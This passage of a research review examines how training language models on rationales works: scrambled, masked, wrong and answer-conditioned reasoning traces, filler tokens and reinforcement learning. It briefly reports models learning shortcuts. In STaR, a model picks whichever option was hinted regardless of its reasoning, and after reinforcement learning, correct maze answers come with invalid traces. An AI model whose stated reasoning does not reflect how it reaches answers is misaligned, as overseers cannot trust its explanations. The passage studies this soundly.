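In the first case, the student has to write r before it answers, and its answer depends on what it wrote. A student trained on scrambled rationales can at best write a jumble of likely words, which is a poor basis for an answer, and it may never reach one. Scores on QuaRel suggest that students often failed to answer. With scrambled rationales before the label, the three students scored 32.9%, 45.3% and 20.5%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

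In the second case, the answer depends only on the question. The rationale affects the answer only during training, when the student learns to give more probability to "strength" and "throw" after a question about a pitcher. The order of these two words makes little difference to what the student learns. It may make some difference, since scrambling lowered the score in all nine combinations, by 1.2 points on average, but the students kept most of the 8.3 points they had gained from intact rationales.

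### Which words carry the gain

Next, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced a random share of each rationale's tokens with a mask symbol. Masking up to about 20% did little harm, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. Beyond 40%, students that wrote the rationale first got rapidly worse, and at 60% they were worse than students trained on labels alone. Many of them filled their output with mask symbols until they hit the length limit. Students that answered first did somewhat better than students trained on labels alone until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, and after that they did about as well.

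Students keep the whole gain at about the same level of deletion if the remaining tokens are chosen carefully. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output, to find the 15 rationale tokens that most influenced GPT-2's choice of label. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Students trained on the label followed by the 15 tokens scored about one point higher, on average, than students trained on the label and the full rationale. Again, scrambling the tokens made almost no difference.

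Tokens picked by people helped the students less than tokens picked by gradients. Crowdworkers marked up to 15 words in each QuaRel rationale that seemed necessary for answering the question. Their choices raised GPT-2's score by 8.0 points over labels alone, compared with 12.2 for the gradient method's choices. The other two students gained about 1.5 points from the crowdworkers' choices and nearly 6 from the gradient method's. The crowdworkers marked only 59% of the tokens that the gradient method chose, so they may have left out useful words that looked unimportant to them. A different annotation task might have produced better choices.

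These results leave open whether any words related to the answer would help. To test this, the researchers replaced the rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the label according to Word2Vec, an older method that represents words as points in space. For the label "bodybuilder", these might include "wrestler" and "athlete". The replacements had almost no effect, changing scores by −1.3 to +0.9 points. The useful words in a rationale are therefore those that connect the question to its answer, such as "strength" in the baseball example.

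The same control rules out the explanation that writing a rationale helps the student only by giving it more tokens to predict, whatever those tokens are. The similar words also gave the student 15 more tokens to predict, but these were not enough to produce the same benefit.

### Filler tokens as a control

A rationale placed before the label also gives the model extra computation. In the filler test described earlier, that computation accounted for only part of the benefit to GPT-2.

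The control is limited because filler tokens can't return a model's results to its first layer as new input. At each filler token, the model can look at the question again and store results that later positions can use, but the token itself is the same whatever the model has computed. When a model writes "4 × 6 = 24", the 24 becomes input for the next step. Written steps therefore let a model do more computations in sequence, while filler mainly lets it do more in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) states formally that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with any polynomial number of filler tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Written steps can take it beyond that class.

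Within this limit, filler can still match written reasoning on some tasks, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. Early tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler, and small transformers learned to use it only with special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that newer models do benefit. Their accuracy improves as the filler gets longer, then levels off and falls, much like GPT-2's in the earlier experiment. The control therefore has to be repeated with each new student, because one model may benefit from filler even if an earlier one didn't.

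### Computation, supervision and reasoning

Extra computation, supervision on relevant words and reasoning at test time are separate benefits, and Wadhwa and colleagues tested conditions that combine them differently.

| Training text | Extra computation before the answer | Supervision on relevant words | Possible reasoning at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | No | No | No |
| Filler, then label | Yes | No | No |
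| Label, then similar words | No | No | No |
| Label, then rationale | No | Yes | No |
| Rationale, then label | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth of the five conditions gave the best results, so supervision on relevant words was enough to produce the largest gain in these experiments. The last condition offers all three benefits, but it also exposes the student to its own mistakes. For small models on commonsense questions, the harm from these mistakes seems to outweigh whatever the models gain by reasoning.

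Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) separated the effects in a study of robots, *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its rationales contained plans, subtasks and the positions of objects. In simulated tasks, filler lowered the success rate by 3.8 points on average compared with training on movements alone. Learning to write rationales as a separate task alongside the movements raised it by 1.9 points, and learning to write them before any training on movements raised it by 5.4.

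The researchers also trained a version of the model on rationales followed by movements, but left out the rationale in some examples so that the model could act without one. On the standard set of 90 simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing rationales, nearly as often as a model that always wrote them (90.8%). But writing the rationale at test time helped on more varied tasks with a real robot. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The researchers suspect that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the model to memorise their rationales, which would make writing them out unnecessary.

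### Larger models and harder questions

Wadhwa and colleagues' evidence comes from commonsense multiple-choice questions, many of which require one relevant fact rather than a chain of steps. Answering first works less well for arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that both of their students did slightly better with the rationale before the answer, although every score was below 8%. Ho and colleagues' gains on MultiArith also came from writing out the steps before the answer.

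Another limit is that some rationales are answer-conditioned, meaning that the teacher saw the answer before writing them. The advantage of not having to write a rationale first does not depend entirely on these rationales, because Hsieh and colleagues' teacher did not see the answers. But the effect of showing the teacher the answer varies with the task. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that it harms students in mathematics and code but not on multiple-choice questions.

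Larger models also benefit from training on justifications that follow the answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (*Post-Reasoning*, 2026) fine-tuned ten models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on about 3,500 mathematics problems. Each training text contained the question, the correct answer and a justification that the model itself had written, and only the justification counted toward the loss. Although this training never rewarded the models for producing the right answer, the fine-tuned models' immediate answers were more accurate than the original models' in 82 of 90 comparisons.

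Some of this gain requires no training. Asking the original models to answer and then justify the answer beat asking for the answer alone in 75 of the 90 comparisons. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, scored 37.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions when asked for the answer alone, 40.2% when also asked to justify it, and 45.2% after the training. Sin and colleagues interpret the effect to mean that a model asked to give reasons may already compute some of them while it produces the answer.

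On hard competition problems, immediate answers remained mostly wrong. The accuracy of Llama-3.3, the largest of the ten models, rose from 6.7% to 11.8% on one such set. Sin and colleagues accept that problems that require searching through many possibilities may still need reasoning before the answer. They also cite studies of vision tasks in which training a model to answer first and explain afterwards worked less well than training it without any reasoning.

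When a student has to reason before answering, the order of the reasoning matters in large models too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter student on long reasoning traces and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average score rose from 54.2% to 66.3%. Removing every sentence with a word such as "wait" or "but" from the traces lowered the trained student's score by only 3.3 points. Shuffling the steps of each trace, while keeping the words within each step in order, lowered it to 56.1%, less than two points above the score before training.

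## Long reasoning traces with wrong steps or wrong answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and smaller models it had trained on long reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version, R1-Zero, learned to write such traces through reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more probable. Attempts earned points for a correct final answer and for following the required layout. The score did not depend on the reasoning steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built on this approach with further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce R1.

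DeepSeek also gathered about 600,000 reasoning traces that had passed a correctness filter, added 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. A filter on final answers lets wrong steps through, yet the fine-tuned models still learned a great deal. Researchers therefore began to test whether the steps, and later the answers, need to be correct.

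### Altered digits, missing words and foreign steps

Li and colleagues shuffled the steps of their training traces and also damaged the traces in several other ways. For each kind of damage, they trained a new copy of the 32-billion-parameter student on the same 4,618 traces, all of which originally had right answers. They trained another student on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four mathematics benchmarks. The student scored 54.2% before training and 66.3% after training on undamaged traces.

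| Change to the traces | Accuracy, by share changed |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 (all traces) |
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (100%) |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (100%) |

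Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Students trained on traces with damaged structure learned the style of reasoning but not the substance. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of answers opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", with nothing before it to reconsider. Students trained on traces containing steps from other traces wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The problem was not length or vocabulary, since their answers were long and full of reconsidering words.

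The digit experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each digit has a probability q of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, which is sometimes the original one. The right digit then appears with probability

$$(1 - q) + \frac{q}{10},$$

and each wrong digit with probability q/10. At q = 0.7 these values are 0.37 and 0.07, so the right digit is still about five times as likely as any other, and a student that picks the most probable digit gets it right. At q = 1 all ten digits are equally likely and the traces contain no arithmetic at all. That may be why accuracy holds up at 70% and collapses at 100%. Random noise averages out over thousands of examples. An error that went the same way every time, such as 25 for 4 × 6, would not.

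Inserting steps from other problems was the most harmful of the three structural changes, but it is partly a change of content. The inserted steps break the order of the argument and are irrelevant to the question. The benchmarks are also small. Training on wrong answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points.

Li and colleagues also trained the same student on short worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. Its average score fell from 54.2% to 43.8%, whereas training on long traces with wrong answers raised it.

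### Closeness to the student's own writing

Short solutions may do harm because they are unlike anything the student model would write. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of training text: solutions written by people, model-written traces with right answers, and model-written traces with wrong answers. The teacher, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong attempt where both existed. In another condition, the teacher reworded the human solutions and was told to keep them correct and add no detail.

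The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent.

| Task and student | Human solutions | Human solutions, reworded | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
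| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30 | 37 | 32 | 34 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39 | – | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | – | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama 8B | – | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | – | – | 18 | 34 |

Students trained on wrong model-written traces score higher than students trained on correct human solutions in every row that has both. Each figure is the best test score a student reached at any point in training, which somewhat inflates the scores in all conditions. The GSM8K students trained on only 594 examples.

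Rewording helped in all five comparisons, by 3 to 18 points. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the reworded text being closer to what the student would have produced. They measured closeness by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Rewording lowered perplexity very little, from 3.996 to 3.873, yet the larger Gemma student gained seven points. The teacher may also have changed something else, for example by laying out every solution the same way or spelling out steps that people had skipped.

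Another of their experiments holds closeness nearly constant and varies the errors. The teacher deliberately wrote completely flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and the researchers mixed these with its correct ones. All the mixtures were about equally familiar to the 2-billion-parameter student, with a loss of 0.55 to 0.59 at the start of training, compared with 0.86 for human solutions. Accuracy on MATH nevertheless fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, then to 14%, 12% and finally 8% when they made up all of it. Before training, the student scored 12%. Text in a familiar style can therefore still lower a student's accuracy if the reasoning is bad enough.

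Results on Countdown support the same conclusion. Its solutions need an exact sequence of operations, and students trained on right answers scored about twice as high as those trained on wrong ones.

### 25,778 wrong traces

The largest direct comparison is in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers had Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in a right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. The researchers trained four student models separately on each set and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent after training with the standard loss.

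| Student | Before training | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across all students and two versions of the loss, training on wrong answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that training on right answers gave. Results for individual students varied more. In the table, Llama kept about 79% of its improvement, and Qwen3-4B did slightly better with wrong answers than with right ones. The pattern also held with a Gemma teacher, with science questions instead of mathematics, and with the much longer traces that Qwen3-4B writes in its "thinking" mode, although with those traces the larger of the two students lost 2.1 points.

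Students improved even on questions for which they had seen only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these questions rose by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 points for the version trained on right answers, so the model trained on wrong answers had evidently not memorised them. The wrong attempts at a question may also have disagreed with each other, leaving no single answer to memorise.

Yu and colleagues explain these results with their Behavioral Hypothesis, which is that long traces mainly teach a student how to approach a problem, by breaking it into parts, linking the steps and keeping going, while the student fills in facts it already knows. To test this, they used questions that the students could already answer. From a pool of about 17,000, they kept those that the student got right at least seven times in eight, which left 444 questions for a student with 8 billion parameters and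 643 for one with 14 billion. They used many traces per question to bring the training set up to its usual size. The students improved about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random questions. They can hardly have improved by learning the answers, since they usually got these questions right before training.

The variety of questions also mattered little. With the total number of traces roughly fixed, training on 500 questions with up to 128 attempts each worked as well as training on 16,000 questions with up to four each. The kind of trace mattered much more. Qwen3-4B reached 22.8% after training on NuminaMath solutions, which averaged 426 tokens, and 45.6% after training on traces that averaged 9,062 tokens, though the two sets also had different questions.

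One pair of traces printed by Yu and colleagues illustrates both the hypothesis and a difficulty with it. The question asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}.$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 2008/4 = 502. The wrong trace includes the cancellation and writes out the fractions, but starts counting one place too late and gets 503/2. A student could learn good habits from it, but could also learn that products of this form cancel, which is true and useful. We can't tell from a trace like this whether the student gains from the behaviour or from the content.

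### Traces from the wrong maze

Separating the two requires traces that have the form of reasoning but contain nothing true about the question. Such traces are hard to write in ordinary language and harder to check, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes. A student model receives a 30 by 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and has to write a legal path.

The training traces record the work of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell n the score

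$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It takes the cell with the lowest score off the list ("close"), adds that cell's open neighbours ("create"), and repeats this until it closes the goal. Each line of the trace gives one such action with the cell's coordinates and both parts of its score. A program can replay the trace and flag any line that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent or closes a cell that was never on the list.

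The students had about 380 million parameters, started from random values and learned only from the 500,000 training mazes. One group trained on paths alone, and another on the correct search trace followed by the path. For a third group, the researchers gave each maze the search trace of a different maze, followed by its own correct path. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which the student wrote a legal path.

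| Training mazes and text | Loop-free (Wilson) | Loop-free (Kruskal) | Loop-free (depth-first) | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson: path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson: own trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson: another maze's trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls: own trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls: another maze's trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

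Irrelevant traces worked about as well as relevant ones for the first set of mazes and much better for the second. Students in the swapped condition never wrote a valid trace, even when the path that followed was correct. When students trained on each maze's own trace gave a correct path, the trace they wrote was valid between 81% and 98% of the time, depending on the mazes. That share fell to 52% in a separate test with longer searches than any in training.

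When correct and swapped traces were mixed, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy. As the share approached 100%, accuracy recovered and matched or passed the level for correct traces alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. This makes sense if a student model can learn either to use the trace or to ignore it, but has trouble when the trace is only sometimes relevant.

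None of this explains why an irrelevant trace helps so much. The trace gives the student extra computation before it writes the path, as filler tokens do, but the main comparison has no filler condition, so it can't be used to measure how much of the gain comes from this. Training on hundreds of thousands of lines about coordinates and neighbouring cells may also help. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers another possible explanation, that the tokens of a trace store intermediate results of a computation, whatever they mean when read as English. A student could then use a trace in a way that the A\* checker would reject. The maze results are compatible with this account but do not test it.

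The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that training on steps from other problems left a student model ten points below its untrained level. That student was already competent, whereas one trained from scratch has no skill to lose. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results for a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, and similar ones from a companion study of question answering by Bhambri and colleagues. The tasks also differ. A student model solving a mathematics problem often needs a number from one step to take the next, so a trace about another problem gives it nothing to build on, while one solving a maze can reread the walls from the question at every move.

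### Near misses, hard questions and old knowledge

In these experiments, "wrong" usually describes only the last line of a trace, so the results do not show that correctness is unimportant. Chandra and colleagues read ten right and ten wrong traces from each of two teachers. For one teacher, six of the wrong traces had only minor problems and four of the right ones were fundamentally flawed. For the other, the counts were seven and two. One right trace answers a question about choosing four courses from six. It reaches the correct answer, 9, by counting the same three programmes three times. If many right traces are bad and many wrong ones are good, the two training sets differ less in quality than their labels suggest, and it is not surprising that students trained on them perform similarly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, and that their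 conclusion applies to local slips rather than to a breakdown of reasoning.

The two sets may also differ in difficulty, because Yu and colleagues sorted traces by their answers without matching the questions. A question that the teacher gets right 15 times out of 16 adds 15 traces to the right set and one to the wrong set, and the reverse is true of a question that it gets wrong 15 times. The wrong set therefore has a larger share of hard questions. It is also 16% larger. If students learn more from hard questions, the difference in difficulty could hide harm done by the errors. The experiment on questions that the students could already answer is evidence against this, since they learned about as much from those easy questions as from random ones, but it used only the two larger students.

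Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, directly examined the role of question difficulty. They divided a public set of traces by whether the question was easy or hard, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on either right traces only or a mixture of right and wrong ones. Each cell gives the student's percentage accuracy with right traces only, followed by its percentage accuracy with the mixture. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark.

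| Training questions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.0 / 40.2 | 31.3 / 30.6 | 20.8 / 20.1 |
| Hard | 45.6 / 47.3 | 33.1 / 33.5 | 25.8 / 26.9 |
| All | 44.6 / 42.9 | 32.3 / 32.5 | 24.7 / 23.7 |

Errors hurt on easy questions in all three columns and helped slightly on hard ones. Only the 4.8-point gap on AIME 2024 is large, so the evidence for the pattern is its consistency more than its size. Su and colleagues kept the wrong traces because of this pattern and because 88% of their training data was hard.

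They suggest that wrong traces for hard questions teach the student to tell valid reasoning from invalid by contrast. Fine-tuning offers little support for this explanation, because its loss treats right and wrong traces alike. A simpler explanation is that a long attempt at a hard problem can contain pages of sound work before it fails. A trace for an easy problem has few steps, so one bad step is a large part of what the student learns from.

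Finally, the student may already have most of the ability it needs. Yu and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a benchmark problem was right. For Qwen3-4B, this happened on 62.8% of problems before training, 69.6% after training on right traces and 69.5% after training on wrong ones. The average attempt was right only 19.1% of the time before training, and this rate more than doubled in both cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from reaching a right answer more reliably on problems the student could already sometimes solve.

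Li and colleagues found a similar result across several student models. One round of training helped about as much as letting the untrained model make 2 to 16 attempts and keeping the best. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems in one benchmark even with eight attempts, improved very little from training on the same traces.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary model the opening part of a reasoning model's trace and lengthened it until the ordinary model solved the problem. On competition problems, it needed only 11.9% of the tokens on average. For about 70% of problems, a longer opening could turn a success back into a failure. Fan and colleagues conclude that the early steps activate an ability the model already has. But the opening can also contain the key idea for that particular problem, in which case it supplies knowledge as well.

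These findings support a limited version of the Behavioral Hypothesis. Training on long traces, even ones that end in wrong answers, can make a student model more reliable if it has already learned the relevant material but uses it unreliably. There is much less reason to expect wrong traces to teach a model mathematics it hasn't learned.

### Errors planted on purpose, then reinforcement learning

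Naturally occurring wrong traces contain many kinds of error. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) instead planted one kind at a time, and found that students trained on the corrupted solutions performed much worse. They sorted a small model's mistakes on GSM8K into six types, such as using the wrong operation, leaving out a step or inventing a number. A program then inserted one type of error into correct solutions, changed every later number that depended on it, and rewrote the final answer to match. They varied the type of error, its place in the solution (first or last equation) and the share of corrupted solutions (10% to 100%). They also included solutions in which only the steps or only the answer was wrong. With an uncorrupted baseline, this made 361 set-ups.

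The student was OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean solutions, it solved 43.61% of questions in at least one of two attempts. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy on this measure fell steadily to 13.80%, and in the worst set-up it fell almost to zero. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. This fits a 2024 finding by Havrilla and Iyer, cited by Chandra and colleagues, that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but few errors that spoil every later step. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, perhaps because this combination teaches the student to disregard its own reasoning when it gives its answer.

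This decline is far steeper than anything in Yu and colleagues' results, and several differences could explain it. GSM8K is easy, and errors did more harm on easy questions in Su and colleagues' experiments. The planted errors also follow rules that a student can learn. If every solution in the training set swaps multiplication for division in its first equation, a student that imitates the data correctly will do the same. Invented numbers, which the program drew at random, did the least damage, which fits this explanation. However, it doesn't explain why random miscalculations did more damage than invented numbers.

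Misra and colleagues then gave every student reinforcement learning on the uncorrupted questions, rewarding right answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the earlier corruption. The worst set-up ended 1.83 points below the baseline, and a student's score before reinforcement learning barely predicted its score afterwards. Fine-tuning still mattered, since the model reached only 35.00% with reinforcement learning alone, but almost any fine-tuning was enough. Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples of addition with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.30% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.71% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean solutions.

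Misra and colleagues say that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Learning the form may have helped partly because the scoring accepted an answer only in an exact layout. The margin between set-ups should also be treated with caution, because eight examples with right sums led to a score of just 60.93%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums should be eight points better. The study covers one small model and one dataset, and its remedy requires questions with checkable answers, which many uses of explanations lack.

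Answers can recover without the steps recovering too. Valmeekam and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to their maze students. For the student trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Distillation alone can have a similar effect outside mazes. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found more errors in a distilled student's steps even where its answers were right.

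## Explanations written with the answer in view

A correctness filter discards every question that the teacher gets wrong, and these tend to be the hard ones. Many developers keep these questions by showing the teacher the right answer and asking for a rationale that reaches it. The new rationale passes the filter and may contain no false statement. In mathematics, however, students trained on these rationales can do much worse than students trained on rationales that the same teacher wrote without seeing the answer. A trace can therefore end in the right answer without being useful for training, and Yu and colleagues' students improved after training on traces that ended in wrong answers.

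### STaR and its hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built this rescue into a loop in which a model learns from its own rationales. Their model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. One round of the loop has four steps:

1. GPT-J reads a few worked examples and a training question, then writes a rationale and an answer. If the answer is right, the rationale joins the training set.
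2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-J gets the question again with the right answer marked, and writes another rationale. This one joins the training set if it ends on the marked answer.
3. The researchers delete the hint from the question, so the training example looks as if GPT-J had needed no help.
4. Fine-tuning starts again from the original GPT-J, and the resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

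Without the hint, the loop eventually stalls because questions the model can't solve never enter the training set. Sampling more varied attempts instead produced more correct answers reached through bad reasoning, and the resulting models did worse.

The hint raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on answers alone. On GSM8K it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Rationales written with the hint covered 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions but only 0.5% of the GSM8K ones, so GPT-J apparently seldom wrote a GSM8K solution that reached the correct answer, even when shown that answer.

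Some rationales that passed the filter were poor. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. GPT-J wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". In runs where some training prompts kept their hints, the model learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where a man might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then answered "train station", the hinted option.

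### What the student will not have

At test time the student receives only the question, x, and samples its rationale, r, from P(r | x). A teacher that also receives the right answer, a, samples from a different distribution, P(r | x, a).

The correctness filter depends on the answer too, but it has a much weaker effect. If the teacher writes without the answer and the filter keeps the rationales that end on a, each rationale makes up this share of what remains:

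$$\frac{P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)}{P(a \mid x)}.$$

The filter only changes the proportions of rationales that the teacher would write anyway. If the teacher gets the question right half the time, no rationale can become more than twice as common. A prompt that shows the answer has no such limit, and can make the teacher open with "We need to arrive at 502", which it would have no reason to write without seeing the answer.

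Zelikman and colleagues describe the hinted model as a stand-in for the unhinted one as a source of rationales. Statisticians who sample from a stand-in normally give less weight to samples that the real source would rarely produce, but STaR gives full weight to every rationale it keeps.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Student, Many Teachers* that the problem is worst when the teacher sees only a short final answer, because it then has to invent the steps that lead there. Other developers show the teacher a full solution, or reward it for explaining a known solution in a way a student can follow.

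### Two training sets with one difference

Lee and colleagues measured how much harm the mismatch does, using Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote two answer-blind traces under an ordinary prompt and two answer-conditioned traces under a prompt that added the right answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. All the traces went through the same correctness filter. For 935 problems, at least one trace of each kind passed, and the researchers put one answer-blind trace in one training set and one answer-conditioned trace in another. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, using the same settings.

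They also tried three other instructions for a teacher that sees the answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% before training.

| How the teacher wrote the traces | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 95.1 |
| Answer-blind, then cut to the length of the answer-conditioned traces | 95.0 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9 |
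| Answer shown, with a request to derive first and state it only at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, neutral "final-check" instruction | 93.7 |
| Answer shown, neutral "out-of-band" instruction | 94.3 |

Training the model on its own answer-blind traces left its accuracy unchanged. Training it on answer-conditioned traces lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, and the gap was between 15.6 and 16.6 points with each of three random seeds. The loss was larger on harder problems. It was 4.9 points on GSM8K, while on MATH-500 it was zero at the easiest of five levels and 21.4 points at the fourth. On 60 AIME problems it was about 27 points, with accuracy of 71.7% after answer-blind training and 44.4% after answer-conditioned training.

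Answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, but their length does not explain the damage, because answer-blind traces of the same length did no harm (second row of the table).

The instruction given to the teacher mattered more than whether it saw the answer. Asking the teacher to derive the answer first recovered almost three-quarters of the loss, and the neutral instructions recovered nearly all of it. Lee and colleagues trained the two neutral versions with a slightly different set-up, under which a run using explanations written without seeing the answer scored 96.2%. Seeing the answer alone may therefore lower the score by about two points, and most of the remaining loss comes from asking the teacher to argue towards it.

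The penalty appeared in all eight reasoning models tested, ranging from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It also appeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. Traces from an Nvidia model lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 points, and traces from a GLM model lowered it by 10.2. In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution, students passed 58.8% of one set of tests instead of 68.3%, even though every program in their training data had passed its own tests.

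Training on answer-conditioned traces can still be better than no training. It raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 79.6% to 82.4%, while answer-blind training raised it to 89.7%. *TraceForge* also cites an earlier method, Trace Inversion, in which training on invented traces outperformed training on answers alone.

STaR shows the model the answer only for questions it fails, so Lee and colleagues also tested adding traces for those questions, written with the answer shown, to the answer-blind ones. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2% and the DeepSeek model's from 92.2% to 90.7%. The added questions were new to the student, but in these tests that did not make up for the teacher having seen the answers when it wrote the traces.

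### An answer in the opening lines

A teacher that argues towards a known answer tends to mention it early. Lee and colleagues call a trace answer-first if it states the right answer within the first fifth of its length. For a set of traces C, the answer-first rate is

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2\big],$$

where pos(c) is the point at which trace c first mentions the answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The rate was 26.6% for answer-blind traces, 36.0% with the instruction to derive first, and 47.4% with the request to reach the answer. It is a crude measure. More than a quarter of the answer-blind traces count as answer-first, perhaps because some problems are quick to solve and some answers are small numbers that turn up anyway.

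To test whether the answer-first traces caused the damage, the researchers split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that gave the answer early and 497 that gave it late, and trained a student on each group. A difference between these students could also come from the problems in each group, so the researchers trained two more students, one per group, on the answer-blind traces for the same problems.

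| Traces | Problems in the early group | Problems in the late group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2 | 86.2 | 22.0 |
| Answer-blind | 94.0 | 94.8 | 0.8 |

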